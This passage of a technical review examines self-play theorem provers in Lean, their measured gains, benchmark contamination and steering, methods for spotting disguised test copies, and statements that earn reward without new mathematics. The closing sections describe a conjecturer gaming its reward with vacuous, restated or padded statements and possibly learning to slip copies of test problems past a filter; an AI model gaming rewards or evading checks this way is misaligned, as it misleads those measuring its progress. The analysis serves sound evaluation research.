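After training, the prover produced more than twice as many correct proofs of its own training conjectures but proved only three more of them, so it mainly became much more reliable at statements it could already prove. Some of the 142 it left unproved are false, because nobody filtered them by hand. It proved nine of the 14 alpha-open conjectures before training and nine after. The share of correct proofs on these rose by 3.9 points, but only after the semi-open conjectures were added to the training set, and 14 conjectures are far too few to generalize from.

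Onda and colleagues similarly conclude that the skill may not carry over to new types of problem without more sophisticated training. They didn't test the prover on a benchmark of human problems or train a control on existing topology theorems. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that o3 can produce many usable Lean statements, but provides little evidence about Δ.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* gives a precise meaning to two theorems being neighbours. It links theorems *x* and *y* only if every prover *f* in a given class has nearly the same chance of proving each:

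$$|\mathrm{succ}(x,f)-\mathrm{succ}(y,f)|\le\varepsilon .$$

One kind of conjecturer then takes a random step along these links. If a prover reaches a 90% success rate on *x*, its rate on a neighbour must be at least 90% − ε, so transfer between neighbours is guaranteed by definition. The guaranteed rate falls with distance, and with ε at 5 points it is only 40% after ten links. Experiments are needed to find how many links separate miniF2F problems from a system's conjectures.

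### Goedel-Prover-V2's easier and harder problems

Lin and colleagues generate problems in two ways, as one part of a much larger method. They don't train the generator on whether its problems are provable.

One of these systems, by Lin and colleagues, makes conjectures from failed proofs. A failed proof often splits a theorem into smaller goals and leaves some unproved. The Lean tactic `extract_goal` turns an unproved goal and its hypotheses into a separate theorem statement, which is usually easier than the original. The statement may be false, because an earlier step in the failed proof may have been a mistake, so Lin and colleagues add both the statement and its negation to the training problems.

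The other approach prompts a general model, Qwen3-32B, in ordinary language. Qwen3-32B first tries to solve an existing problem. It then writes easier versions or parts of the problem if the prover has failed on it, or harder versions if the prover has succeeded. A translator puts the results into Lean. Language models then discard the problems they judge trivial or false, but the negations of the false ones stay in. Like GAR and STP, this approach aims to keep problems near the edge of the prover's ability, but it uses a fixed rule and a filter instead of a trained conjecturer.

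The resulting prover was the best open prover at the time. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 88.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, and 90.4% when it could correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. On PutnamBench it solved 86 problems with 184 attempts per problem, while the far larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solved 47 with 1,024.

None of this isolates the contribution of the invented problems. The model trains on them after two stages that use proofs from DeepSeek's provers and examples of corrected errors. Reinforcement learning and the averaging of model weights come afterward. Lin and colleagues study reinforcement learning and averaging separately, but not the invented problems. A control would skip the stage with invented problems, spend the same computation on more proofs of existing ones, and keep the remaining stages unchanged.

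In GAR's run with an untrained conjecturer, the prover did not benefit from the problems that this fixed model wrote. But the run started from the finished Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which had already trained on problems of this kind, so they may have helped earlier and then stopped helping.

### AlphaProof's variants of a single problem

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, uses invented problems after its main training. Its 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and guides a search through possible proofs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). When a long search fails on a hard problem, a separate generator writes many variants of that problem, such as simplifications and generalizations. The network then trains on the variants and keeps trying the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

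They tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, without geometry, and on Putnam problems from even-numbered years since 1990, which they had kept out of training. Learning from variants raised the solve rate by about 15 percentage points on both sets, compared with a search that used 12 TPU-hours per problem. (A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.) The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives the solve rates by subject:

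| Subject | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Variants, 50 TPU-days | Variants, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 53.1 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
| Olympiad number theory | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 13.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Putnam algebra | 41.2 | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| Putnam analysis | 43.0 | 51.8 | 64.3 |
| Putnam number theory | 39.5 | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
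| Putnam geometry | 39.5 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

The gains are large in nearly every subject. The exception is Putnam geometry, probably because it contains few problems.

But the runs with variants used far more computation than search alone. Fifty TPU-days is 100 times the 12 TPU-hour search budget, and 500 is 1,000 times. At 50 TPU-days no Olympiad subject gained 15 points, so the 15-point average must come from a larger budget. Search alone also gained more than 10 points on both sets when its budget grew by a factor of 360, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours. If it kept gaining at that rate per doubling, another factor of 1,000 would add about 12 points without any variants. Its gains may well level off sooner, but only a search with 500 TPU-days per problem would show how much of the 15 points comes from the variants.

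Even a fair comparison of that kind would not measure Δ. The generator sees the test problem and bases its practice material on it, so success shows that the system can train itself to prove one particular theorem. To measure transfer, Hubert and colleagues would have to adapt the network to one problem and then test it on others.

AlphaProof's main training is closer to the question, though it has no conjecturer. A language model translated about 1 million human problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of these must be unfaithful to the original problems, but Hubert and colleagues kept them because the system can try to prove or disprove any well-formed statement. The mistranslations are, in effect, unplanned conjectures. The solve rate on held-out problems rose steadily during this training, but without a run on faithful translations alone, we can't tell whether the mistranslations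 helped.

### The gains side by side

Only GAR's miniF2F gain on Goedel-Prover-V2-8B has a matched control. The gains for STP, LeanConjecturer and GAR's second prover are measured against the starting model, and Minimo's are measured against its earlier checkpoints. AlphaProof is compared with a search that used much less compute. The STP row is for the run without the benchmarks' validation problems.

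| System | Generator's reward | Benchmark | Gain | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP | trains on conjectures with 1 to 8 correct proofs out of 32 | miniF2F, ProofNet | 6.8 and 2.1 points | starting model |
| Minimo | learns to write conjectures labelled as hard | 35 Kleene theorems, 10 Natural Number Game levels | curves only | earlier checkpoints |
| LeanConjecturer | none | 14 of its own conjectures | no more proved | starting model |
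| GAR, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) if *s* > 0 | miniF2F | 2.9 points over the control, 2.5 over the starting model | matched: same sampling budget on a fixed set of problems |
| GAR, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) if *s* > 0 | miniF2F, ProofNet, PutnamBench | 3.7 points, 3.2 points, 2 problems | starting model |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | none | miniF2F, PutnamBench | not isolated | none for the invented problems |
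| AlphaProof, test-time variants | none in the loop, which trains the prover | Olympiad and Putnam problems | about 15 points on each | search with up to 1,000 times less computation |

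## Contamination and steering towards the test

GAR's prover solved seven more miniF2F problems than its matched control. Before cleaning the training corpus for their own, unrelated prover, Zhu and colleagues found 16 of miniF2F's 244 test problems in it. An accidental leak can therefore involve more problems than the gain that researchers are trying to attribute to conjectures.

A system that generates its own practice problems is still exposed to the usual sources of benchmark contamination. It can also amplify them, and it introduces a new one.

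### How test problems get in

Base models train on text from the web, where miniF2F's statements have been public since 2021 and worked solutions to contest problems and textbook exercises are easy to find. A run with conjectures and its control share a base model, so most of this contamination cancels out of Δ, but some may remain. For example, the base model may have partly memorized a solution but write Lean too poorly to use it. The run with conjectures trains on more accepted proofs, so it may learn enough Lean to turn that solution into a valid proof while the control does not. Δ would then include a problem that the prover solved by recalling a solution rather than finding one.

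Seed statements can also contain test problems, because the people who collect them use the same archives as the benchmarks' creators. *Pythagoras-Prover* builds the hardest part of its training data from contest forum posts and from the AMC, AIME, olympiad and harder MATH problems in a public collection. MATH, the AMC, the AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad also supplied 210 of miniF2F's 244 test problems. Some overlap is likely unless somebody removes it, and translation makes it hard to recognize. If a forum user restates an old contest problem in her own words and software translates her version into Lean, the result may share little text with the benchmark's version.

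Generating variants multiplies such a leak. For *Pythagoras-Prover*, a language model writes four variants of each hard problem, and the supervised part of the training uses only the variants. A test problem in the collection could therefore become four altered copies in the training data. A conjecturer can also produce variants of a leaked problem over many rounds. The control would train on the leaked seed as one statement among thousands, while the run with conjectures might also train on dozens of variants of it, so even a leak that both runs share can raise Δ.

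The conjecturer can also leak test problems even when every seed is clean. It is a language model, usually built on the same base model as the prover, and given a seed about two real numbers, it may reproduce a theorem from its training data. When Onda and colleagues had o3 write theorems similar to those in mathlib, most of the valid ones were not new.

There is also a hint that models have memorized the formal benchmarks. In *Conjecturing*, Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 contest problems in English, without the answers, and asked for each answer in Lean. Some outputs used helper functions such as `IsMagicSquare`, which exists only in the benchmark's formal version. Sivakumar and colleagues read this as a sign of contamination. The evidence is suggestive, but many Lean programmers would choose the same name, and neither model was trained as a conjecturer.

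Among remembered test problems, the conjecturer's reward is highest for those the prover can only just prove. These tend to be the leaks that matter most, because practice on them can turn an occasional success into a reliable one. Generating more conjectures also creates more chances for leaks. STP generated 3.6 million, so if one in 100,000 were a recognizable copy of a test problem (an invented rate), there would be 36 copies.

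Finally, test scores can influence a system even if no test problem enters the training data. Developers save many checkpoints of a model during training and try different filters and settings. If they keep whichever version scores best on the test set, they partly select for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will score about 1.5 points too high on average. If the developers pick the best of ten checkpoints for the system with conjectures but take only the last checkpoint of the control, Δ is inflated by the same amount. Searching the training data can't detect this. Developers can avoid it by making such choices on the validation half of the benchmark and running the test once.

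### Why one cleaning is not enough

Developers usually clean a training set once, before training starts, which works for a fixed set of statements. But a self-generating system produces most of its statements after that cleaning, and filtering the seeds doesn't remove the conjecturer's memory of the benchmark, which is stored in its weights.

Conjectures have to be checked for copied test problems in every round, after the conjecturer writes them and before either model trains on them, because the conjecturer changes during training. It might copy no test problems in round 1 but reproduce several by round 20, after drifting towards contest-style problems because they earn more reward. Once the prover has trained on a leaked problem, the only reliable fix is to return to an earlier checkpoint.

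STP produced about 75,000 conjectures per round. Comparing each of them with all 1,102 test problems in the current versions of miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench would require about 83 million comparisons, which would take little compute compared with checking 5 million proofs in Lean.

If a conjecture that fails the filter earns a reward of zero, the conjecturer learns to avoid the filter, which it can do by writing copies of test problems that the filter can't recognize. It is probably safer to drop the conjecture from the batch without assigning it any reward, and to publish how many were dropped in each round. A rising count would be a warning that the conjecturer was moving towards the test.

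### Steering, and the case for it

Steering directs practice towards the source of the test problems without using any of those problems. For example, STP's full run gave extra weight to the validation halves of miniF2F and ProofNet.

A contaminated score overestimates how well the prover would do on new problems of the same kind. A steered score can be accurate about such problems, but it supports a narrower claim. It can show that conjectures modelled on American school contests improve the proving of problems from those contests, but not that self-generated conjectures improve theorem proving in general. The narrower claim may still be worth making, but it is little evidence of improvement in other areas, such as algebraic topology.

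There is a good case for steering. Students prepare for an exam with past papers, and nobody calls that cheating as long as the exam itself is new. Somebody who needs a prover for a particular subject should train it on that subject, and benchmarks have validation halves for developers to use. No training set is neutral, either. LeanWorkbook contains many inequalities, so a system that takes its seeds from LeanWorkbook is steered towards miniF2F even if nobody planned it.

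The defence depends on disclosure and, when measuring Δ, on treating the conjecturer and the control equally. If the conjecturer aims at the validation problems, the control should at least be free to practise on them. Otherwise Δ combines the benefit of conjecturing with the benefit of knowing what the test looks like. A second benchmark that nobody steered towards, drawn from a different source, shows how far the improvement extends.

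Steering can be hard to distinguish from contamination. A random split of a benchmark can put one version of an exercise in the validation set and another, with only the numbers changed, in the test set. A conjecturer that imitates the validation version then produces something very close to the test version, even though its developers followed the rules. So a steered system needs more careful checks for copies of test problems than an unsteered one.

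### Looking for a disguised copy

Here is the miniF2F problem about *ab* ≤ 1 again, followed by a disguised copy of the kind a conjecturer might write:

```
theorem algebra_sqineq_2unitcircatblt1 (a b : ℝ)
    (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1

theorem conjecture_5182 (x y : ℝ)
    (h : 2 - y * y = x * x) : 1 ≥ y * x
```

The copy renames the theorem and its variables, moves one square to the other side of the equation, writes the squares as products, and turns the final inequality around. It is still the same problem, and a line of algebra converts a proof of either version into a proof of the other.

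**Exact matching after renaming** is the check that needs the least computation. It deletes the theorem's name, renames the variables `v1`, `v2` and so on in order of appearance, and looks for identical text. The first hypothesis becomes `v1^2 + v2^2 = 2` and the second becomes `2 - v2 * v2 = v1 * v1`. These differ, so the check misses the copy, though it would have caught one that changed only the variable names.

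**N-gram overlap** looks for runs of *n* consecutive tokens that two texts share. (A token here is a symbol or a name.) After renaming, the longest run common to both statements is nine tokens long:

```
(v1 v2 : ℝ) (h1 :
```

A search for shared five-token runs therefore flags the copy, but a search for ten-token runs does not. The five-token match is accidental, since the shared run only declares two real numbers and begins a hypothesis, so the same search would also flag many unrelated inequalities.

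**Embedding similarity** treats two statements as near-duplicates if a language model's numerical representations of them have a high cosine similarity. STP uses the same measure to match conjectures to unproved statements. Embedding similarity doesn't depend on exact wording, so it would probably catch this copy. It would probably also flag the theorem that *a* + *b* ≤ 2 under the same hypothesis, which is a different problem. And it could miss a copy that substitutes *a* = √2 cos *t* and *b* = √2 sin *t*, because the claim becomes 2 sin *t* cos *t* ≤ 1, which looks like a trigonometry exercise. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed copies. The Pythagoras-Prover team used a small trial to choose a threshold of 0.75 for removing duplicates within its own training data.

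**Comparing elaborated terms** relies on elaboration, the step in which Lean translates the text of a statement into an internal term before checking it. The term spells out everything the notation leaves implicit and identifies variables by position, so differences in lettering and layout disappear. The reversed inequality can disappear too, because Lean defines 1 ≥ *yx* as *yx* ≤ 1 and a comparison can unfold that definition. The other changes remain. Lean's terms for *xy* and *yx* are different, even though the two are equal by a theorem about multiplication. This check also misses the copy, although it gives almost no false alarms.

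A more powerful option is to have Lean try to prove each statement from the other. Sivakumar and colleagues use a check of this type, BEq+, to compare machine translations with reference versions, and it could work here too. They warn that it can reject equivalent statements that look different, but a few standard tactics should be enough to connect the two statements above. The tactics also have to stay weak, because any two true theorems imply each other. A strong prover could "derive" a miniF2F problem from a theorem about topology by proving the problem from scratch, without using the theorem.

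With all of these methods, developers still have to judge whether a variant with new numbers is too close to the test problem, preferably before they see the scores. For example, the theorem that *ab* ≤ 4 if *a*² + *b*² = 8 has essentially the same proof as the test problem. Exact methods treat it as a different theorem, while an embedding would probably flag it. A prover that has practised on it has more or less seen the test problem, but a textbook chapter on inequalities might contain several exercises like it.

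### What two teams did

Zhu and colleagues relied mainly on exact matching. For Lean code, they removed comments and proofs, replaced the theorem's name, and compared what was left with every available version of each benchmark. They also compared problems written in ordinary language, after standardizing the mathematical notation. They checked six benchmarks, including MathOlympiadBench (olympiad problems), ProverBench (olympiad and undergraduate problems), and FATE (abstract algebra).

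| Benchmark | Test problems found in the corpus | Test problems in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 16 | 244 | 6.6% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 9 | 360 | 2.5% |
| ProofNet | 2 | 186 | 1.1% |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 0.3% |
| PutnamBench | 1 | 672 | 0.1% |
| FATE | 0 | 350 | 0% |
| All | 29 | 2,137 | 1.4% |

The corpus drew on LeanWorkbook, other teams' collections of formal proofs and a contest forum, so it isn't surprising that the contest benchmarks overlapped with it most. Zhu and colleagues removed every training example connected with a match before training their models.

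The removed examples made up at most 0.034% of the corpus, or 11.55 million tokens, but their share of the corpus is the wrong measure of contamination. The corpus can contain many worked examples based on a single problem, so there could be up to 400,000 tokens for each leaked problem, which is plenty for a model to memorize a solution.

The leak could have raised a weak prover's miniF2F score more than a strong one's, because a weak prover fails more of the problems. Zhu and colleagues' best model scores 94.3% after the cleaning. If the 16 problems were typical, it would fail only about one of them, so leaving them in could have added about one solved problem. STP without the validation sets scores 57.2% at 128 attempts. A prover at that level would fail about seven of the 16, and learning those seven would add 2.9 points. Published gains from conjectures are about that size, and several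 come from provers in that range, so contamination is a bigger concern for the older, weaker systems.

Sixteen is also a minimum. The method replaces the theorem's name but apparently not the names of variables, so it would miss a copy with *x* and *y* in place of *a* and *b*. To avoid false alarms on short, generic statements, Zhu and colleagues automatically confirm a match only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, unless the copy is identical to the last character or comes with a matching problem in English or a recorded source. The *ab* ≤ 1 problem has only about 50 characters apart from its name, and many of miniF2F's statements are equally short, so the automatic check would not confirm other copies of them. The search also could not cover what the Qwen models they started from had already seen in pretraining.

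*Pythagoras-Prover* describes a broader sweep. The team discarded a training example if any of five checks connected it with either half of miniF2F or with PutnamBench:

1. exact matching of standardized English and of Lean with renamed variables;
2. shared runs of ten tokens in English or five in Lean;
3. embedding similarity;
4. comparison of elaborated statements;
5. comparison of proofs, after removing variable names and constants.

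The fifth check compares the sequence of tactics in the proofs. Both theorems about *ab* have a one-line proof that calls `nlinarith` with the fact that the square of a difference isn't negative, so their proof outlines are identical and the check would catch the disguised copy. However, a large share of LeanWorkbook's inequalities have the same outline.

The combination should miss much less than exact matching does, but *Pythagoras-Prover* doesn't report how much each check removed. Taken literally, the five-token rule for Lean code would discard nearly every theorem that begins by declaring two real numbers *a* and *b*, so either the team used larger tokens or the sweep removed a great deal of harmless material. The team also trained on a very large number of machine-written variants, and it is unclear whether the sweep ran before or after the model wrote them. In a conjecturing system,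 a sweep run only beforehand would miss any test problems the conjecturer reproduced from its training data.

### Testing without the training data

Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training data, and even developers can't search the pretraining data of a base model they downloaded, but both groups can still change the test.

One way to check for contamination is to alter a benchmark's problems and see whether the prover does worse, as it should if it has memorized the originals. The Pythagoras-Prover team built MiniF2F-ALF to do this. They used GPT-5.5 to write five variations of each miniF2F test problem, changing the numbers, variables and structure of the statement. They then kept the two variations least similar to the original, as measured by an embedding, for a total of 488 statements.

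Every prover they tested scored lower on the altered set. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, Pythagoras-Prover-32B from 89.8% to 85.0%, and the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover from 86.1% to 83.2%. The team calls the test only "contamination-sensitive", because the smaller drop for its 4-billion-parameter model could also be due to the model's training on variations of the same kind.

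The drop may not reflect memorization, because altering a number can make a true statement false. If we change only the 2 in *a*² + *b*² = 2 to a 3, then *ab* can be as large as 1.5 and the claim that *ab* ≤ 1 fails. The team compiled all 488 statements and had a language model judge whether they were well formed, but neither step establishes that a statement is true.

The pattern of failures also suggests that some of the altered statements are false or much harder than the originals. Four provers, two from each family, all failed on 22 of the 244 original problems. If the altered problems were equally hard, we'd expect all four to fail on about 44 of the 488, but they all failed on 68. The extra 24 are 4.9% of the altered set, enough to account for the whole drop. Provers that had memorized different problems should fail on different problems, whereas all four would fail on a false or much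 harder statement. It's possible that all four had memorized the same problems, especially as much of the Pythagoras training data consists of proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. Someone could check by trying to disprove the 68 statements.

The two 32-billion-parameter models disagree on 17 of the altered problems and 9 of the originals, which is about the same rate because there are twice as many altered problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* also uses these counts to argue that the altered problems are better at telling strong provers apart, but the similar rates don't support that.

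Altered problems would be more useful for measuring Δ than for judging a single prover, because both runs face the same false or difficult statements, which affect both scores alike. If the run with conjectures leads by three points on both the original and the altered problems, remembered wording is unlikely to explain the lead. If the lead vanishes on the altered set, the conjecturer may well have been reproducing test problems. No published comparison of a conjecturing system with a matched control includes this test. The test would need a lot of sampling, since the difference between two small differences is noisier than either of them.

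Another approach is to hide the names, as Li (2026) did in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* with 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, the arithmetic tutorial that also served as a test for Minimo. Li scrambled the names of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem with random characters, at five levels of severity. Five models received the scrambled definitions and earlier theorems in the prompt, and each attempted every problem five times at each level.

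GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved significantly fewer problems when the names were scrambled. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant change. All five took longer to answer, which Li attributes to having to reconstruct the logic without familiar names. Part of the delay could instead arise because random strings usually break into more tokens than ordinary words.

This is mildly reassuring about DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the one specialized prover in the group. But an insignificant result on 68 problems doesn't exclude a modest loss (the *p*-value for GPT-5 was 0.086), and Li points out that the scrambled problems still have the recognizable structure of arithmetic. The method is also hard to apply to miniF2F. The Natural Number Game is small enough to fit in a prompt, whereas a contest proof may need any of thousands of mathlib theorems, which provers have learned by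 name. A simpler test would remove only the names of the benchmark problems. A name like `putnam_1988_b1` identifies the exact problem, so if a prover did worse without it, that would suggest the prover had relied on recalling the problem.

Software can also generate test problems that have never existed before. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, produced two kinds from templates. One asks whether a small Turing machine, an idealized computer with a few internal states, ever stops. There are already more than 16 million such machines with three states. The other asks for a proof that two expressions mixing arithmetic with operations on binary digits are equal, as in

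$$x+y=(x\oplus y)+2\,(x\wedge y),$$

where ⊕ adds binary digits without carrying and ∧ finds the places where a carry occurs. With 16 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solved 57.5% of the Turing machine problems and 12% of the others. Goedel-Prover-SFT solved none of the 200 Turing machine problems, although its published miniF2F score is 57.6% with 32 attempts, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model, solved 98.

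No prover can have memorized these problems, but low scores on them aren't evidence of having memorized miniF2F, because practice on contest algebra teaches a prover little about Turing machines. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a prover's skill extends beyond its training, so their problems are better suited to exposing steering than contamination.

New exams avoid this difficulty because people write fresh problems of a familiar kind every year. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from Anthropic, on the 2025 Putnam exam. The agent worked in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq, on a machine without internet access, and proved 10 of the 12 problems at an estimated cost of $1,760. Formal solutions in Lean appeared online in December 2025, but Baudart and colleagues give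 the model's training cutoff as May 2025, so the model could not have learned them in training. They also report that another agent, Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems in Lean.

New problems need new formal statements, and nobody has had time to find the mistakes in them. The first formal version of problem A3, about a two-player game, allowed "never move" as a winning strategy, and the agent proved the theorem that way. It found a real proof only after Baudart and colleagues pointed it to a different formalization.

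These results are good evidence that general agents can solve Putnam problems they haven't seen. They don't bear directly on conjecturing, since neither agent is a prover that trained on its own conjectures, and one exam is far too short to measure Δ. A score of 10 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate from about 52% to 98%. For a paired test to show a significant difference between two runs, one run would have to solve at least six problems (half the exam) that the other missed, even if the other solved none that it missed.

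Combining several exams would help, and self-generating systems are unusually well suited to this because they take in no new human mathematics during training. An exam is therefore a clean test if it is newer than the base model, the seeds and any other model in the loop, even if the run takes place after the exam. A run started today from STP's 2024 base model and seeds could use every contest since then. The Putnam would be too hard for a prover of that size, but the AMC and AIME produce dozens of suitable problems a year, and the main work would be formalizing them carefully.

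## What kinds of statements the reward produces

A conjecturing system can still practise on poor material even if its training data contain no test problems. Its reward depends mainly on whether Lean accepts at least one proof of a conjecture and how often the prover finds one, so a conjecture can be rewarded without containing any mathematics worth learning.

### Four ways to earn reward without new mathematics

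Contest inequalities often fix the scale of some positive numbers by assuming that they add up to 1, or that their product is 1. A conjecturer that puts both assumptions into one statement might write this:

```
theorem vacuous (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h1 : a + b + c = 1) (h2 : a * b * c = 1) :
    a^5 + b^5 ≤ c / 100
```

Three positive numbers that add up to 1 are each below 1, so their product is below 1, and `h2` contradicts `h1`. A prover that finds this contradiction can prove the conclusion, even though it is arbitrary. If that happens in 3 of 32 attempts, the conjecture gets the same reward as a real theorem with the same pass rate.

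Other statements are provable only because of Lean's conventions:

```
theorem truncated (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) :
    (a - b) * (a^2 + 7 * b^3) = 0

theorem by_zero (x : ℝ) (h : x^2 = 0) : (x + 5) / x = 0
```

Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so *a* − *b* is 0 whenever *a* ≤ *b*. For ordinary integers, the first statement is false whenever 0 ≤ *a* < *b*. In the second, *x* has to be 0, and Lean defines 5/0 as 0, although division by zero is normally undefined. Practice on such statements has some use, because a prover has to know these conventions. It could also raise a benchmark score for the wrong reason, since some benchmark problems are easy only because of a mistake in the Lean version, such as the ProofNet exercise on primitive roots that GAR's prover solved.

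A conjecturer can also restate its seed. This is the inequality 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² again, with a new letter and one term moved:

```
theorem restated (y : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 1) :
    (1 + y) * (1 + y) - y^2 ≥ 1
```

A restatement should have about the same pass rate as its seed, so copying pays best when the prover proves the seed only occasionally.

Finally, a statement can be hard just because it is long:

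```
theorem long (a b c d : ℝ) :
    2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 ∧ 2*b*c ≤ b^2 + c^2 ∧
    2*c*d ≤ c^2 + d^2 ∧ 2*d*a ≤ d^2 + a^2
```

Each part amounts to the fact that a square isn't negative. Suppose the prover proves each part in 90% of attempts, and its mistakes on different parts are independent. One part alone would earn 0.10 under the reward 1 − *s*. Fourteen parts joined by "and" would have a pass rate of 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, so the combined statement would earn 0.77. That pass rate is also below STP's cut-off of 1/4.

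This happens in practice. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* cites Minimo as a system whose conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper. Without its judge, Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer drifted towards long conclusions made of statements joined by "or".

### The conjectures that Dong and Ma published

Dong and Ma print three conjectures from the last round of STP's Lean run. They chose them by hand to illustrate the conjecturer's quality, so typical ones are probably worse. The seed for one of them was the theorem that *n* − 1 divides *n*ᵏ − 1 if *n* is at least 2. With its name and notation slightly simplified, the new conjecture is:

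```
theorem remainder_bound (x n : ℕ) (h : n > 1) :
    (x^n - 1) % (x - 1) ≤ 1
```

The symbol `%` means the remainder after division. When *x* is at least 2, the familiar factorization

$$x^n-1=(x-1)(x^{n-1}+x^{n-2}+\dots+1)$$

shows that the remainder is 0. When *x* is 1, the expression becomes 0 % 0, which is 0 in Lean. When *x* is 0, both subtractions stop at zero and the expression is 0 % 0 again. The remainder is therefore always 0, and the conjecture claims only that it is at most 1.

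The hypothesis that *n* is greater than 1 is also unnecessary. If *n* is 0, the number being divided is 0, and if *n* is 1, the conjecture divides a number by itself. The extra hypothesis probably comes from the seed, where *n* is the base of the power and assuming it is at least 2 excludes the bases 0 and 1. The conjecture uses *n* for the exponent but keeps an equivalent assumption about it, so the base can now be 0 or 1. The prover may therefore have to handle two cases that make sense only under Lean's conventions.

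Dong and Ma concede that the bound is not tight and that the conjecture is too unusual to appear in any dataset. They suggest that the conjecture may still help the model connect algebra with number theory. This is modestly plausible, because the proof has to turn a fact about divisibility into one about remainders, a routine step in many Lean proofs.

The generalization of (1 + *x*)² is better. It is the inequality (1 + *x*)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + *x*ⁿ for *x* between 0 and 1 and every *n* ≥ 1. Setting *n* = 1 gives (1 + *x*)² ≥ 1 + *x*, which implies the seed because *x*² is at most *x* on that interval. The seed's one-line proof no longer works because `nlinarith` cannot expand a power with an unknown exponent. The prover must use induction or a general result such as Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + *x*)ᵐ ≥ 1 + *mx*.

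This bound is also slack, because even (1 + *x*)ⁿ is at least 1 + *x*ⁿ, so slackness is a poor reason to reject a conjecture. The more important difference is that proving the inequality requires a method that proving its seed does not, while proving the remainder conjecture mostly requires rewriting its seed in another notation.

The third conjecture replaces a constant in the sum of a geometric series with a variable *a* and assumes 0 < *a* ≤ 1. The formula holds for every real *a*. The inequality above also holds for *x* greater than 1, so all three published conjectures contain an unnecessary hypothesis.

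An example that Dong and Ma print to show the format of their prompts is much odder. It assumes that three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, and part of its conclusion compares 3/4 with

$$\frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2}+\frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2}+\frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2}.$$

Each denominator is 1, so this part compares 3/4 with 3. The 3/4 comes from the seed, where it is the exact maximum of a different expression. This conjecture may not have passed STP's filters, but it is the kind of statement they need to remove.

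### Filters, and what gets past them

The direct test for a vacuous statement is to replace its conclusion with `False` and run the prover on the result. If Lean accepts a proof, the hypotheses contradict each other. If the prover fails, that is much weaker evidence that they are consistent, because it may have missed the contradiction, and well-hidden contradictions are the kind that earn a high reward. The test also can't detect `truncated` or `by_zero`, whose hypotheses are consistent.

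Finding values that satisfy every hypothesis is more conclusive. Lean's `plausible` tool looks for counterexamples by trying random values, and Isabelle has a similar tool, `nitpick`. They can keep the prover from wasting attempts on false conjectures, but a random search would struggle to satisfy even a harmless hypothesis, such as that several real numbers add up to 1, because random real numbers almost never add up to exactly 1.

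A language model can choose better values to try. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to propose a counterexample and prove in Lean that it works. They create practice problems by deleting one hypothesis from a proved theorem and asking for values that satisfy the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion. If the model succeeds, the deleted hypothesis was necessary. For example, deleting *n* ≥ 1 from the inequality above allows *n* = 0, and the claim becomes 1 ≥ 2.

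Before deleting anything, they have Lean remove the hypotheses that the known proof doesn't use. This would be an easy way to tidy up conjectures, but *Learning to Disprove* warns that a proof can use a hypothesis that isn't necessary. For example, one proof of the inequality applies Bernoulli's inequality and uses *x* ≤ 1 in its last step, from 1 + *x* to 1 + *x*ⁿ, while another goes through (1 + *x*)ⁿ and never needs it.

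**Automatic tactics** can remove statements that are too easy. LeanConjecturer, by Onda and colleagues, first runs `exact?`, which searches for an existing theorem that proves the conjecture immediately, and then `aesop`, a general-purpose search tactic. The first tactic removed 62% of the valid conjectures, and `aesop` could prove only 9% of the rest.

The other 91% were not necessarily difficult. Onda and colleagues point out that some may be false, and many easy statements are outside the range of any particular tactic. Their list of generated theorems that a prover has verified includes the fact that the empty set is semi-open. Another theorem on the list is that if *A* and *B* are pre-open (each contained in the interior of its own closure), then the interior of *A* ∪ *B* lies inside the interior of the closure of *A* ∪ *B*. Any set is contained in its closure, so the conclusion holds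 without either hypothesis. The printed proof still runs to more than 20 lines, most of which repeat the same few tactics.

**STP's elegance score** is meant to discourage conjectures with needlessly complicated conclusions. For a conjecture *c*, it is

$$E(c)=\frac{\text{length of the shortest accepted proof of } c}{\text{length of the statement of } c}.$$

After the pass-rate test, Dong and Ma remove the lowest-scoring 20% of conjectures. A long statement with a very short proof gets a low score, which makes sense if most of its length adds nothing of substance.

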